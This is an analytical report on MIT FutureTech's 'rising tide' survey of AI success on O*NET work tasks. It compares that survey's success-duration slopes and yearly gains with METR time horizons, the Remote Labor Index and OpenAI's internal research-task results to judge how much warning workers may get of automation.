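# What MIT FutureTech's "rising tide" finding means for forecasting AI's effects on jobs

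## What MIT FutureTech measured and what it found

Economists who forecast AI's effect on employment mostly ask how much work AI will be able to do, and by what year. People who have to plan for that effect, such as a student choosing a trade or a ministry budgeting for retraining, also need to know how much warning they will get. They will get little if AI goes from hopeless to competent at some kind of work within a few months, and more if it improves a little every year.

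The research group MIT FutureTech had experienced workers grade AI's output on thousands of text-based work tasks. The share of usable answers was already high, and it rose gradually with newer models, by similar amounts on short and long tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern a "rising tide" and contrasts it with a "crashing wave", in which success on a narrow set of tasks quickly goes from rare to usual.

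The group released a first version in April 2026 and a revision in July with more than three times as many grades. The revision reached the same conclusion, though most of the numbers changed. An unnamed technology company and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy paid for the work.

### Why forecasters count tasks

An occupation is a kind of job, such as hotel manager or paralegal, and a task is one piece of work within it. MIT FutureTech took its tasks from O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that covers more than 900 occupations. The version the team used contains 18,786 short, general task descriptions, such as "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts" and "Train people in computer system use."

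Forecasters work at the level of tasks because AI rarely takes over a whole job. A language model may draft a project manager's status presentation but be no use in the meeting where the customer objects to it. A researcher can say clearly whether a particular presentation is fit to send, but not whether AI can "do project management." O\*NET also covers nearly the whole economy in one format, so a researcher can compare lawyers with cooks and then add an occupation's tasks back together, though that step has its own difficulties.

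Earlier researchers used O\*NET to estimate exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Typically, they have a language model estimate how much time AI would save on each task, based on the task's description. Other teams have sorted people's conversations with chatbots by O\*NET task to learn what they use AI for. Neither approach measures how good AI's work is. Mertens and colleagues tried to measure that directly by asking people who know the job whether AI's answers would be acceptable.

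### From a task description to a grade

The team first removed tasks that a language model could hardly help with. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, to estimate from all 18,786 descriptions how much time a text-only model would save on each task. The team kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) with an estimated saving of at least 10%. This excluded work done mainly with the hands, like surgery or equipment repair. Because the threshold was low (earlier exposure research had used 50%), many tasks that are only partly text remained.

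O\*NET task descriptions are too vague to use as assignments, so OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each into six concrete examples of about 150 words, set in a plausible workplace. GPT-5 then checked that each example represented a meaningful part of the task, could be answered in plain text, and contained all the information needed. Examples that failed were rewritten up to ten times. The procedure never produced enough valid examples for 232 tasks, which left 11,536 tasks and 69,216 examples.

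The answers came from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They ranged from small open models that run on modest hardware to the leading systems of summer 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. All received the same prompt, with a limit of 700 words.

The team began recruiting graders on 22 September 2025 through Prolific, an online platform that finds people to take part in research. Graders had to live in the United States and have at least six months' experience in the occupation whose tasks they graded. Each grader chose a task from that occupation, confirmed that the example of it was realistic and representative, and read answers from five models. The team did not tell graders that AI had written the answers. Graders also estimated how long the work would take a person, and all the results use these estimates as the task durations. Most estimates were between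 one and ten hours.

Experienced workers graded each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it. A grade of 1 to 3 means the work needs substantial or complete redoing, and 4 to 6 means it helps but needs edits. A 7 meets the minimum requirements as delivered, an 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 exceeds it. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success, so their success rate is the share of answers the workers judged usable without edits. Attention checks and filters for implausible or contradictory responses removed about a third of the data they collected.

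One of the paper's examples is a five-minute task set in a restaurant whose payment system has just failed. At 5:45 p.m. a party of five needs three handwritten bills. Food is taxed at 8% and alcohol at 10%, appetizers are half price until six, the nachos are free, one guest has a $15 gift card, and two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari. The calamari costs $6 after the discount, so each of those two bills should show $3. A weak answer put $6 on both. It handled the taxes, the nachos and the gift card correctly but overcharged the table by $6.48, including tax. The good answer split the calamari correctly. Mertens and colleagues report that the grader complained of factual errors, but they don't give the numerical scores. An answer whose totals a waiter has to correct should score below 7 on their scale.

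Other examples have no single right answer. In one, a hotel manager needs a weekend staff schedule for 150 rooms, with a cap of 760 labor hours, two housekeepers out sick, a broken elevator and a wedding on Saturday night. A good answer is a schedule the manager could post and use. The weak answer included no hours to support its claim that the schedule met the cap and the rules on rest. The grader found it confusing and said that it missed steps. The good answer listed every shift, for a total of 514 hours.

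### Success by quality, occupation and length

Across all 41 models, 60% of the answers in the July data reached a grade of 7 or more. Only 49.7% reached the standard of an average worker, and 27% exceeded it. Treating the 60% as the share of answers that match an average worker's would overstate that share by about ten points.

Success rates differed moderately between job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations, from 49.8% in Legal to 69.0% in Installation, Maintenance and Repair. The survey did not include physical work, so the 69.0% covers only the written side of those trades.

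Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If a task had a 60% success rate, one ten times as long had a rate about 6.6 percentage points lower. In roughly half of the job families, the decline was statistically significant, ranging from 3.5 to 9.7 points for the same increase in length. In the others, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The success-duration curve, which plots success against how long a task takes a person, is therefore nearly flat. By contrast, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a steep curve on research and software tasks.

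The survey also covers two years of model releases, so Mertens and colleagues could compare older models with newer ones. Among leading models, those released in 2025 outperformed those of 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount at every task length. Large models, by contrast, beat small ones mostly on short tasks, and their advantage shrank as tasks got longer.

### The fitted line

Mertens and colleagues use log-odds to describe this progress with a single equation. The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A model that succeeds half the time has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. At a 60% success rate, the odds are 1.5 and the log-odds are 0.41. At 90%, the odds are 9 and the log-odds are 2.20.

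The log-odds scale is convenient because log-odds can rise in a straight line indefinitely, while a success rate cannot pass 100%. How much a given increase in log-odds changes the success rate depends on the starting rate. Adding 0.41 raises a success rate of 50% to 60%, but raises one of 90% only to 93%.

The equation is:

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* × log10(duration) + *d* × release date

For the leading models of each quarter, the July estimates are *a* = 0.438, *b* = −0.308 and *d* = 0.411, with the release date in years since 1 January 2023. Measuring task duration in minutes reproduces the published success rates. Making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 0.308. A model released a year later has log-odds 0.411 higher, which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. This yearly gain in log-odds is the same for a five-minute task and a day-long one, and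 the team found no significant difference when it let the gain vary with task length.

For a 90-minute task, the base-10 logarithm of the length in minutes is 1.954. For a model released in mid-Q2 2024, 1.37 years after the starting date, the log-odds of success are 0.438 − 0.602 + 0.563, or about 0.40, which is a success rate of 60%. For a model released in mid-Q3 2025, the log-odds are 0.91, or 71%. These rates match the paper's headline rise from 60% to above 70%. At the later date, the same line gives 79% for a five-minute task and 63% for a 24-hour task.

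Mertens and colleagues found that success rates rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year and that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They also calculate that the length of task a model can complete at any fixed success rate doubles every 2.7 months. The doubling time comes from the same equation. It looks far more dramatic because the curve of success rate against task length is nearly flat, so raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% to much longer tasks. The team therefore prefers to measure progress by the change in success rates.

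If the trend continues, leading models will complete most of the surveyed tasks at minimally sufficient quality 88–97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length. The forecast is 85–96% for average-worker quality and 78–91% for superior quality. For a 90-minute task, the forecast is about 94% at the start of 2030. The team treats these figures as an upper bound because they depend on AI continuing to improve at its recent pace.

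### What changed between April and July

The April version gave lower figures, and Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* reported some of them: 50% in 2024, 65% in 2025 and 80–95% by 2029.

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks graded | about 3,400 at most | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Share of all answers usable without edits | 60% | 60% |
| Slope of the success-duration curve, all models (log-odds per tenfold increase in duration) | −0.31 | −0.27 |
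| Yearly gain, leading models (log-odds) | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Headline success rate, second quarter of 2024 | about 50%, on three-hour tasks | 60%, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Headline success rate, third quarter of 2025 | about 65% | above 70%, on 1.5-hour tasks |
| Forecast, minimally sufficient quality | 80–95% by 2029 | 88–97% by 2030 |

(The April task count follows from the number of evaluations, at five answers to an example and at least one example to a task.)

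None of the models in either version is newer than August 2025, so July's higher headline rates do not reflect progress in AI between spring and summer. The two versions' results are closer than their headlines suggest. For a three-hour task, the equation in April's appendix gives 57% in the second quarter of 2024 and 68% in the third quarter of 2025, and July's gives 58% and 69%. April's headline figure of 50% seems inconsistent with that version's equation. The forecasts are also closer than they look, because July's extends a year further. One more year at April's pace would raise its forecast from 80–95% to about 85–96%.

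The slope may be flatter in July partly because the team changed its procedure. It showed the answers to each example in a fixed order until February 2026 and shuffled them after that. In the April data, the slope was −0.22 for the shuffled part and −0.34 for the rest. The evaluations added for July presumably all used shuffled answers, which would flatten the combined slope. If so, the July figure is the better one, and it favors the rising tide a little more.

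More data also narrowed the gap between the highest and lowest job families. In April, Legal was at 46.8% and Installation, Maintenance and Repair was at 72.5%, but those figures were based on only 250 evaluations for Legal and 120 for repair.

### Limits of the design

A 60% success rate means that 60% of the AI answers in the survey were acceptable, not that AI can do 60% of tasks, although Axios reported the April figures the second way. Thompson (2026) makes this point in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* about the most capable models, whose work was usable about two-thirds of the time. AI may do some tasks well every time and others poorly, or it may do any given task well only some of the time. In the first case, an employer can hand over the reliable tasks and keep the rest, but in the second, somebody has to check everything. The survey has too little data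 on each task to distinguish these cases, with at most two examples per task and one answer from each model.

The tasks are a selected group as well. The first screening removed more than a third of O\*NET's tasks, and each remaining example had to represent only a meaningful part of its task. Occupations whose workers are hard to recruit online are underrepresented in the data. Mertens and colleagues think those occupations may also be harder to automate, in which case the measured rates are too high for text-based work in general. GPT-5 wrote and vetted the examples and was also one of the models tested, which is another reason to suspect that the questions suited the models.

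Each example also came with all the information needed to answer it, whereas a real hotel manager has to find out that two housekeepers are sick and that the linen will arrive late. Gathering such facts can be much of the job, and regulations may keep some of them out of an AI system. Interviewed by Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Matthias Mertens, the study's lead author, warned against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

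The format also kept the models from doing other things people do at work, such as opening or editing files, using software, or going back and forth with a colleague or customer. Their answers had to be short, which matters most for the longest tasks. One example calls for a nine-month leadership program at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees, with selection criteria, a curriculum, a $150,000 budget and a plan for measuring results. The estimated time for a person to do this is a week. The grader judged an AI answer of at most 700 words. A two-page outline may well not be equivalent to a week of a person's work. If graders were lenient with such answers, the measured success-duration curve would be flatter than the true one.

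The results also depend on the graders' judgment. One person graded all five answers to each example, so no second grader could offset a lenient or hurried one. The team could directly verify work history for only some participants, though it found that their responses did not differ meaningfully from the others'. Graders also judged each text without seeing its consequences. An invented regulation deep in a compliance memo is easier to miss that way than a mispriced dish on a menu.

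The newest models in the survey are now more than a year old, and the July data still appear to be the latest. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, linked to the July version alongside an October interview with Neil Thompson, MIT FutureTech's director. Thompson still cited that version's 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations on 20 November 2026. The July equation predicts a success rate of about 81% on 90-minute tasks for leading models released in late 2026. Grading those models would test that prediction.

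## Rising tides and crashing waves as two shapes of progress

Mertens and colleagues distinguish the two shapes by the slope of the success-duration curve. In a crashing wave, the curve is steep. AI nearly always succeeds on tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails on longer ones. Progress moves that boundary toward longer tasks, so success rises sharply on the tasks it passes and hardly changes on the others. In a rising tide, the curve is almost level. AI does nearly as well on tasks that take a day as on tasks that take ten minutes, and progress raises success rates across all task lengths. Real cases can lie anywhere between these extremes.

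Suppose a model has a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks. If making a task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by 2, the model succeeds on 88% of six-minute tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks. If it lowers them by only 0.308, as for the leading models in the survey, the rates are 58% and 42%. If a better model then moves the 50% point from one hour to ten, success on ten-hour tasks rises from 12% to 50% on the steep curve, but only from 42% to 50% on the flat one.

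However, the shape of progress doesn't determine its speed. How long a task takes to go from rare to usual success depends on the yearly gain in log-odds, which is a different coefficient from the slope. If that gain were 4 a year instead of 0.411 and the curve were as flat as the survey's, every task would go from 10% to 90% success in about 13 months, with short and long tasks improving almost together. The flat slope would still make this a rising tide, but workers would have very little warning. Mertens and colleagues note that a rising tide could be quite disruptive if it came quickly. They base their claim that progress is broad on the flat slope, and their claim that it is gradual on the modest yearly gain.

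### METR's time horizons

The contrasting steep curve comes from METR. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 software and research tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Longer ones include repairing the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes eight hours.

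The team timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. It used the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each of these tasks. Twelve leading models released between 2019 and 2025 then attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt was scored automatically as a pass or a failure. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve of success against task length. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

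Time horizons rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found faster recent growth, with a doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

These measurements are rough, especially for long tasks. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours in the original set, although the horizons of 2025's leading models were mostly in that range. The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. Since May 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

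The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and have a clear test of success. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. A task's length also depends on who does it. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

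### Comparing the slopes

Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data and found that log-odds fell by 1.08 for a tenfold increase in task length, compared with 0.27 in their own survey. The survey estimate pools all 41 models. The estimate from METR's data also appears to pool models, although METR fits each one separately.

The slope can be calculated from METR's published horizons. Kwa and colleagues report that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is 4 to 6 times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time. The log-odds of success are 1.39 at 80% and 0 at 50%, so they fall by 1.39 over a four- to sixfold increase in length, which gives a slope between −1.8 and −2.3 per tenfold increase. With a slope of −1.08, the 80% horizon would be about 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025)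 also reports that the log-odds for individual models fall by an average of about 0.6 per doubling of length, which converts to a slope of −2.0 per tenfold increase.

Pooling flattens METR's curve because its models' success rates drop at very different task lengths. GPT-2's drops at around two seconds and o3's at around two hours, so averaging the models' steep drops produces a long, gentle decline. The survey's models are much closer together, and when Mertens and colleagues fitted each one separately, the curves were not systematically steeper than the pooled one. For single models, the slopes are therefore roughly −2.0 for METR and −0.3 for the survey. This difference is larger than the one in the paper's own comparison, which strengthens the paper's argument.

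### How long one task takes, and how closely others follow

Neither team reports the following figures, which follow from the published coefficients. Going from 10% to 90% success raises the log-odds from −2.20 to 2.20, a gain of 4.39. At the survey's rate of 0.411 a year, this takes 10.7 years. Given the standard error of the yearly gain, the range is about 10 to 12 years if the trend stays linear.

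When a task is ten times as long, AI's log-odds of success are 0.308 lower. Progress adds 0.411 a year, so it makes up that difference in 0.308 ÷ 0.411 = 0.75 years, or nine months. A 24-hour task is 288 times as long as a five-minute one, but AI reaches any given success rate on it only about 22 months later. Success rates on each task therefore rise slowly, while many tasks reach the same rate at close to the same time, so a worker who switches from short assignments to long ones gains little time before AI does the new work as reliably as the old.

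Differences between kinds of work matter about as much. The success rate is 49.8% for Legal and 69.0% for Installation, Maintenance and Repair, a gap of 0.81 in log-odds. The leading models improve by that much in roughly two years.

The yearly gain for METR's tasks is the slope per doubling (0.6) times the number of doublings a year. The last column of the table assumes the same slope for the enlarged set of tasks.

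| | Survey tasks | METR's tasks, trend since 2019 | METR's tasks, trend since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope (log-odds per tenfold increase in length) | −0.31 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Doubling time of the 50% horizon | 2.7 months | 6.8 months | 2.9 months |
| Yearly gain (log-odds) | 0.41 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Time from 10% to 90% success | 10.7 years | 4.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Delay for tasks ten times as long | 9 months | 23 months | 10 months |

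Even in METR's crashing wave, the success rate on tasks of a given length takes about four years to rise from 10% to 90% at the long-run pace, and nearly two at the recent pace. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026), the announcement of the April version, likewise describes METR's surges as taking "just a few years." On the recent trend, the delay between shorter and longer tasks is about the same for METR's tasks as for the survey's. But the survey's tasks take much longer to go from failure to success. Dividing that time by the delay for longer tasks gives about 14 for the survey and 2.2 for METR's tasks on either trend. This ratio measures only the shape of progress, because the speed cancels out.

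The 10.7-year figure is an extrapolation, because the survey's models span only a little over two years. For leading models in mid-2024, fitted success rates ranged from 44% on the longest tasks to 67% on the shortest. Nobody has observed a surveyed task climb from 10% to 90%. The survey contains very little data on the early part of that climb, which would show whether success really rises gradually from near zero.

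### Why the doubling time looks dramatic

The survey shows faster progress than METR's long-run trend when measured by doubling time (2.7 months against 6.8), but much slower progress when measured by yearly gain in log-odds (0.41 against 1.1). The ranking reverses because a doubling time depends on both the speed of progress and the slope of the curve.

Doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.093 for the survey's leading models. Their log-odds on a given task rise by 0.411 a year, enough to offset a doubling in 2.7 months. If the slope were as steep as METR's, a doubling would lower the log-odds by 0.6, and the same yearly gain would take about 17 months to offset it. AI would be improving just as fast at any given task, but the doubling time would be more than six times as long. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve would give an extremely short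 doubling time even if AI had barely improved.

The horizons underlying the doubling time are also strange. Under the July equation, leading models from the third quarter of 2025 have a 50% horizon of about 1,400 hours, or most of a working year. No surveyed task was nearly that long, and a 700-word answer is too little evidence to trust a model with a project of that length.

Computing a horizon from such data would break METR's own rule, which treats task length as too weak a guide to difficulty when most models' slopes are below 0.25 per doubling. The survey's all-model slope is 0.08. METR had already run into the same problem with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that line would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor measure of what the model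 can do.

METR's software tasks have a milder version of the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which models solved it. Tasks that take people longer were generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly changed for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's time horizon could therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require, although both are tenfold increases.

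### Why the survey's curve might be flat

Errors in the survey's task durations could flatten the estimated curve. If a grader reports a two-hour task as taking eight hours, its result is plotted at eight hours, and many such errors make success appear to depend less on task length. Mertens and colleagues tested this by simulation, starting from a true slope of −1.08 and adding random errors to the durations until the estimated slope reached −0.27. This required a median error of a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

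METR's data support Mertens and colleagues. In March, METR (2026) compared its researchers' estimates with timed attempts and found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, as METR assumed, the median error is about a factor of two. Survey participants may be less accurate than METR's staff, but they would have to be far less accurate for their errors to explain the flattening. The errors would have to be larger still if the simulation started from −2.0, the slope for single models. However, the simulation covers only random mistakes, and Mertens and colleagues accept that some flattening is possible.

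Lenient grading of long tasks is harder to dismiss. The team argues that the 700-word limit rarely constrained the models, since 84% of answers were under 600 words, and that where it did, it should have hurt long tasks and made the curve steeper. But this assumes that graders marked short answers down. If they accepted an answer as a good summary of what a person would deliver, the limit would have hidden the difficulty of the long tasks. A few graders could help settle this by comparing AI answers with finished work by people on the same long tasks.

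METR's very short tasks, which have no equivalent in the survey, seem to explain little of the difference. Including them could make the curve steeper, since a model that always succeeds on three-second tasks and always fails on eight-hour ones will have a steep curve. But when Mertens and colleagues left out METR's shortest tasks, the pooled slope only went from −1.08 to −0.99. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found does not explain the difference, because it ends at 30 minutes and most of the surveyed tasks are longer than that.

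Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is probably the more important cause. METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, such as a working program, while much of the survey's work has many acceptable answers. They also sketch a model in which a task is a chain of steps and a single fatal error spoils the result. Success falls steeply with task length if longer tasks have longer chains, but slowly if they mostly add similar, independent parts. METR suspected something similar about the videos, since a question about an hour-long video doesn't necessarily take more steps than one about a short clip.

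Occupation alone cannot explain why the survey's slope is flatter than METR's. In the July data, the slope for Computer and Mathematical jobs is −0.29, close to the overall figure and far from METR's. Comparing tasks only within the same occupation flattens the overall slope to −0.17. The form of the work and the test of success probably matter more. One hidden bug can make a program fail an automatic test, but a manager may accept a written plan for the same software even if one paragraph is weak. If so, the survey's flat curve may apply to written advice and documents in most occupations, but not to longer work in those occupations where each step builds on the last.

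The choice of tasks could also affect how fast success appears to rise. In a METR post on the limits of time horizons, one of the study's main authors wrote that its developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. A set built this way will tend to show rapid improvement. The survey's tasks were not chosen this way, although screening for work that a language model could speed up may have favored tasks that AI already did fairly well.

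### Whether a smooth average hides sudden jumps

Even if the curve is truly flat, it describes an average over thousands of tasks. AI might fail each of 100 tasks every time until a certain date and complete it every time afterward. If those dates were spread evenly over ten years and unrelated to the tasks' length, average success would rise steadily by 10 percentage points a year. The success-duration curve would stay flat, because at any moment AI would have mastered about the same share of short tasks as of long ones.

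This imaginary economy shows the two patterns that Mertens and colleagues found: a flat curve and a rise of 7.9 to 10 points a year. Yet nobody in it sees gradual progress in their own work. A paralegal whose main task is number 63 on the list watches AI fail at it for more than six years and then suddenly succeed. The average gives a government good warning of how much work AI will be able to do, but AI's failed attempts at the task give the paralegal no warning that it is about to succeed.

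The published results cannot rule this out, because they do not show whether AI is consistent or erratic on each task. Thompson and his colleague Damian Saccocio raise this uncertainty as a problem for firms deciding where to trust AI, but it matters just as much for how much warning people get. AI's success on a task can rise gradually if its performance on that task is erratic, but if its performance is consistent, a smooth rise in the average must come from different tasks going from failure to success at different times.

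To separate the two, researchers would have to run the same model several times on the same example and repeat this for each new generation of models. The survey had five different models answer each example once. Those answers still provide some evidence, because if tasks switched from fail to pass one by one, newer models would pass wherever older models of similar size had passed, with few reversals. But one person graded all five answers, so when all five pass, the task may be easy for AI or the grader may be generous. Comparing the two examples of a task would help where different people graded them.

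METR did run its models repeatedly, and its results look much like the imaginary economy. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the model-task pairs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome. If success depended only on the model and the task's length, with each run independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Different models also tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 in Kwa and colleagues' data. So METR's success rates near 50% come largely from averaging tasks a model can do with tasks it cannot, and models may go from failing a given task to succeeding at it faster than even METR's steep curve suggests.

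This evidence is about software and repeated attempts at exactly the same problem, but a worker's task varies from one occasion to the next. The hotel manager who needs a weekend schedule may have to plan around a wedding one week and a broken elevator another. If AI masters such cases one at a time, the manager gets usable schedules in a growing share of weeks, which is gradual progress for planning purposes. The objection is strongest where every case depends on the same missing ability. For example, a model that suddenly became reliable at splitting shared items could start getting nearly all restaurant bills right at once.

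The survey has evidence against sudden jumps for larger groups of workers. When Mertens and colleagues compared older and newer models on the same tasks, performance improved by similar amounts in all but a few job families. A wave that hit office administration one year and management the next would have produced large gains in some families and almost none in others. The gradual rise is therefore a measured result for job families, but it remains an assumption for any single task.

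## Whether progress on whole projects is also gradual

MIT FutureTech's survey tested AI on single written answers, but much paid work consists of whole projects. A client who orders a floor plan, for example, sends sketches and measurements and expects files that open in the right software and agree with one another. To attempt this, a language model has to run as an agent, opening files, using programs, looking at the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hours. On such projects, AI initially did far worse than in the survey, but over the past year it has improved several times as fast.

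### Freelance projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled 240 projects to test whether AI could do remote freelance work from start to finish. The projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The team, mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of the projects from experienced freelancers on Upwork. Each project has a client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

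Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate." At launch, the best of six agents, Manus, passed on 6 of 240 projects, or 2.5%. These were cheap projects, which together had cost $1,720 of the $143,991 total for the set. GPT-5, one of the newest models in MIT FutureTech's survey, passed on four.

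Many of the failures were crude. About 18% of the AI deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete, including videos that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

Scores then rose quickly. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), gives the results of the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update to the index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had already raised the record to 4.17%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

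The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over a year. In log-odds of success, it gained 3.31, from −3.66 to −0.35, or about 3.2 a year. The survey's leading models gained 0.411 a year, so progress on the freelance projects was nearly eight times as fast. The starting point is uncertain because it rests on six successful projects. If the 240 projects are a random sample of such work, the 95% range for the yearly gain is roughly 2.4 to 4, and even the bottom of that range is almost six times the survey's figure.

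The pace was also fairly steady when measured in log-odds. The best score rose by 14 percentage points in the eight months to July and by 25 points in the next four, but the yearly rates in log-odds were about 3 and 4. Most of the apparent acceleration comes from the score starting near the bottom of the scale, where even a large improvement in log-odds adds few percentage points.

A freelancer who watched only the pass rate would have had little warning. But Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators choose which of two AI deliverables was closer to being acceptable. Newer models generally did better in these comparisons, even though nearly all the work still failed. Improvement among failed deliverables is probably the best early signal for work that AI cannot yet do, and the pass rate doesn't measure it.

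### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports something similar inside the company's own research teams. In March, agents working without human help completed an estimated 23% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

| | Start | End | Period | Yearly gain (log-odds) |
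|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 90-minute text tasks | 60% | 71% | Q2 2024 to Q3 2025 | 0.41 |
| Remote Labor Index, best score | 2.5% | 41.3% | October 2025 to November 2026 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI, two to four hours | 23% | 46% | March to October 2026 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% | March to October 2026 | 2.2 |

OpenAI's agents also do much worse on longer tasks. Tasks in the longer band are roughly twice as long as those in the shorter one, and the log-odds of success on them were lower by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The log-odds fall by about 0.6 per doubling on METR's software tasks, but by only 0.093 for the survey's leading models. By this measure, research work at OpenAI looks much more like a crashing wave than a rising tide.

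The kind of task matters even more than its length. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. This gap is 2.4 in log-odds, three times the gap between the highest and lowest job families in the survey, even though technical staff at one company do both kinds of task. A forecast for "AI researchers" as a group would leave out most of this difference.

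These figures come from real work, so the tasks differed between March and October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents. People who learn what agents are good at will delegate those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the models haven't improved. But people who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks, which lowers it. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of either effect.

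It also matters that OpenAI counted only unaided successes. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A long task can therefore be mostly automated and still require a person to be available throughout.

### Other tests of professional work

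Patwardhan and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GDPval benchmark in 2025. It compares AI's work with a professional's in 44 US occupations, on tasks that fall between a written answer and a freelance project. Mazeika and colleagues describe its results as near human parity on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. In the same paper, they report that the best AI score on their own benchmark was 2.5%, so AI did far worse there than on GDPval at about the same time.

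Results for current models are just as far apart. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include a test in which agents use real office software to do multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on this test and about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests require files, tools and many steps, so these features alone do not make work hard for AI. Banking and legal work mostly produces documents and spreadsheets, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index produce something that has to look or sound right.

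High scores on such tests don't guarantee that AI can do the work of a particular workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

The choice of domains can also change how fast progress appears. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing its domains by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. That choice is sensible for tracking the leading models, but it would be a mistake for forecasting employment, because most people work in the fields it leaves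 out.

### Why projects improved faster

The gap between the survey and the freelance projects predates the 2026 models. For leading models from the summer of 2025, the survey's equation gives a success rate of about 65% on text tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. GPT-5 successfully completed 1.7% of the freelance projects, which also had a median length of 11.5 hours. The difference is 4.7 in log-odds. Even a stricter standard that counted only answers better than an average worker's would lower the survey's overall success rate by just 1.4 in log-odds, so most of the difference must come from the work itself and from what an agent has to do to deliver it.

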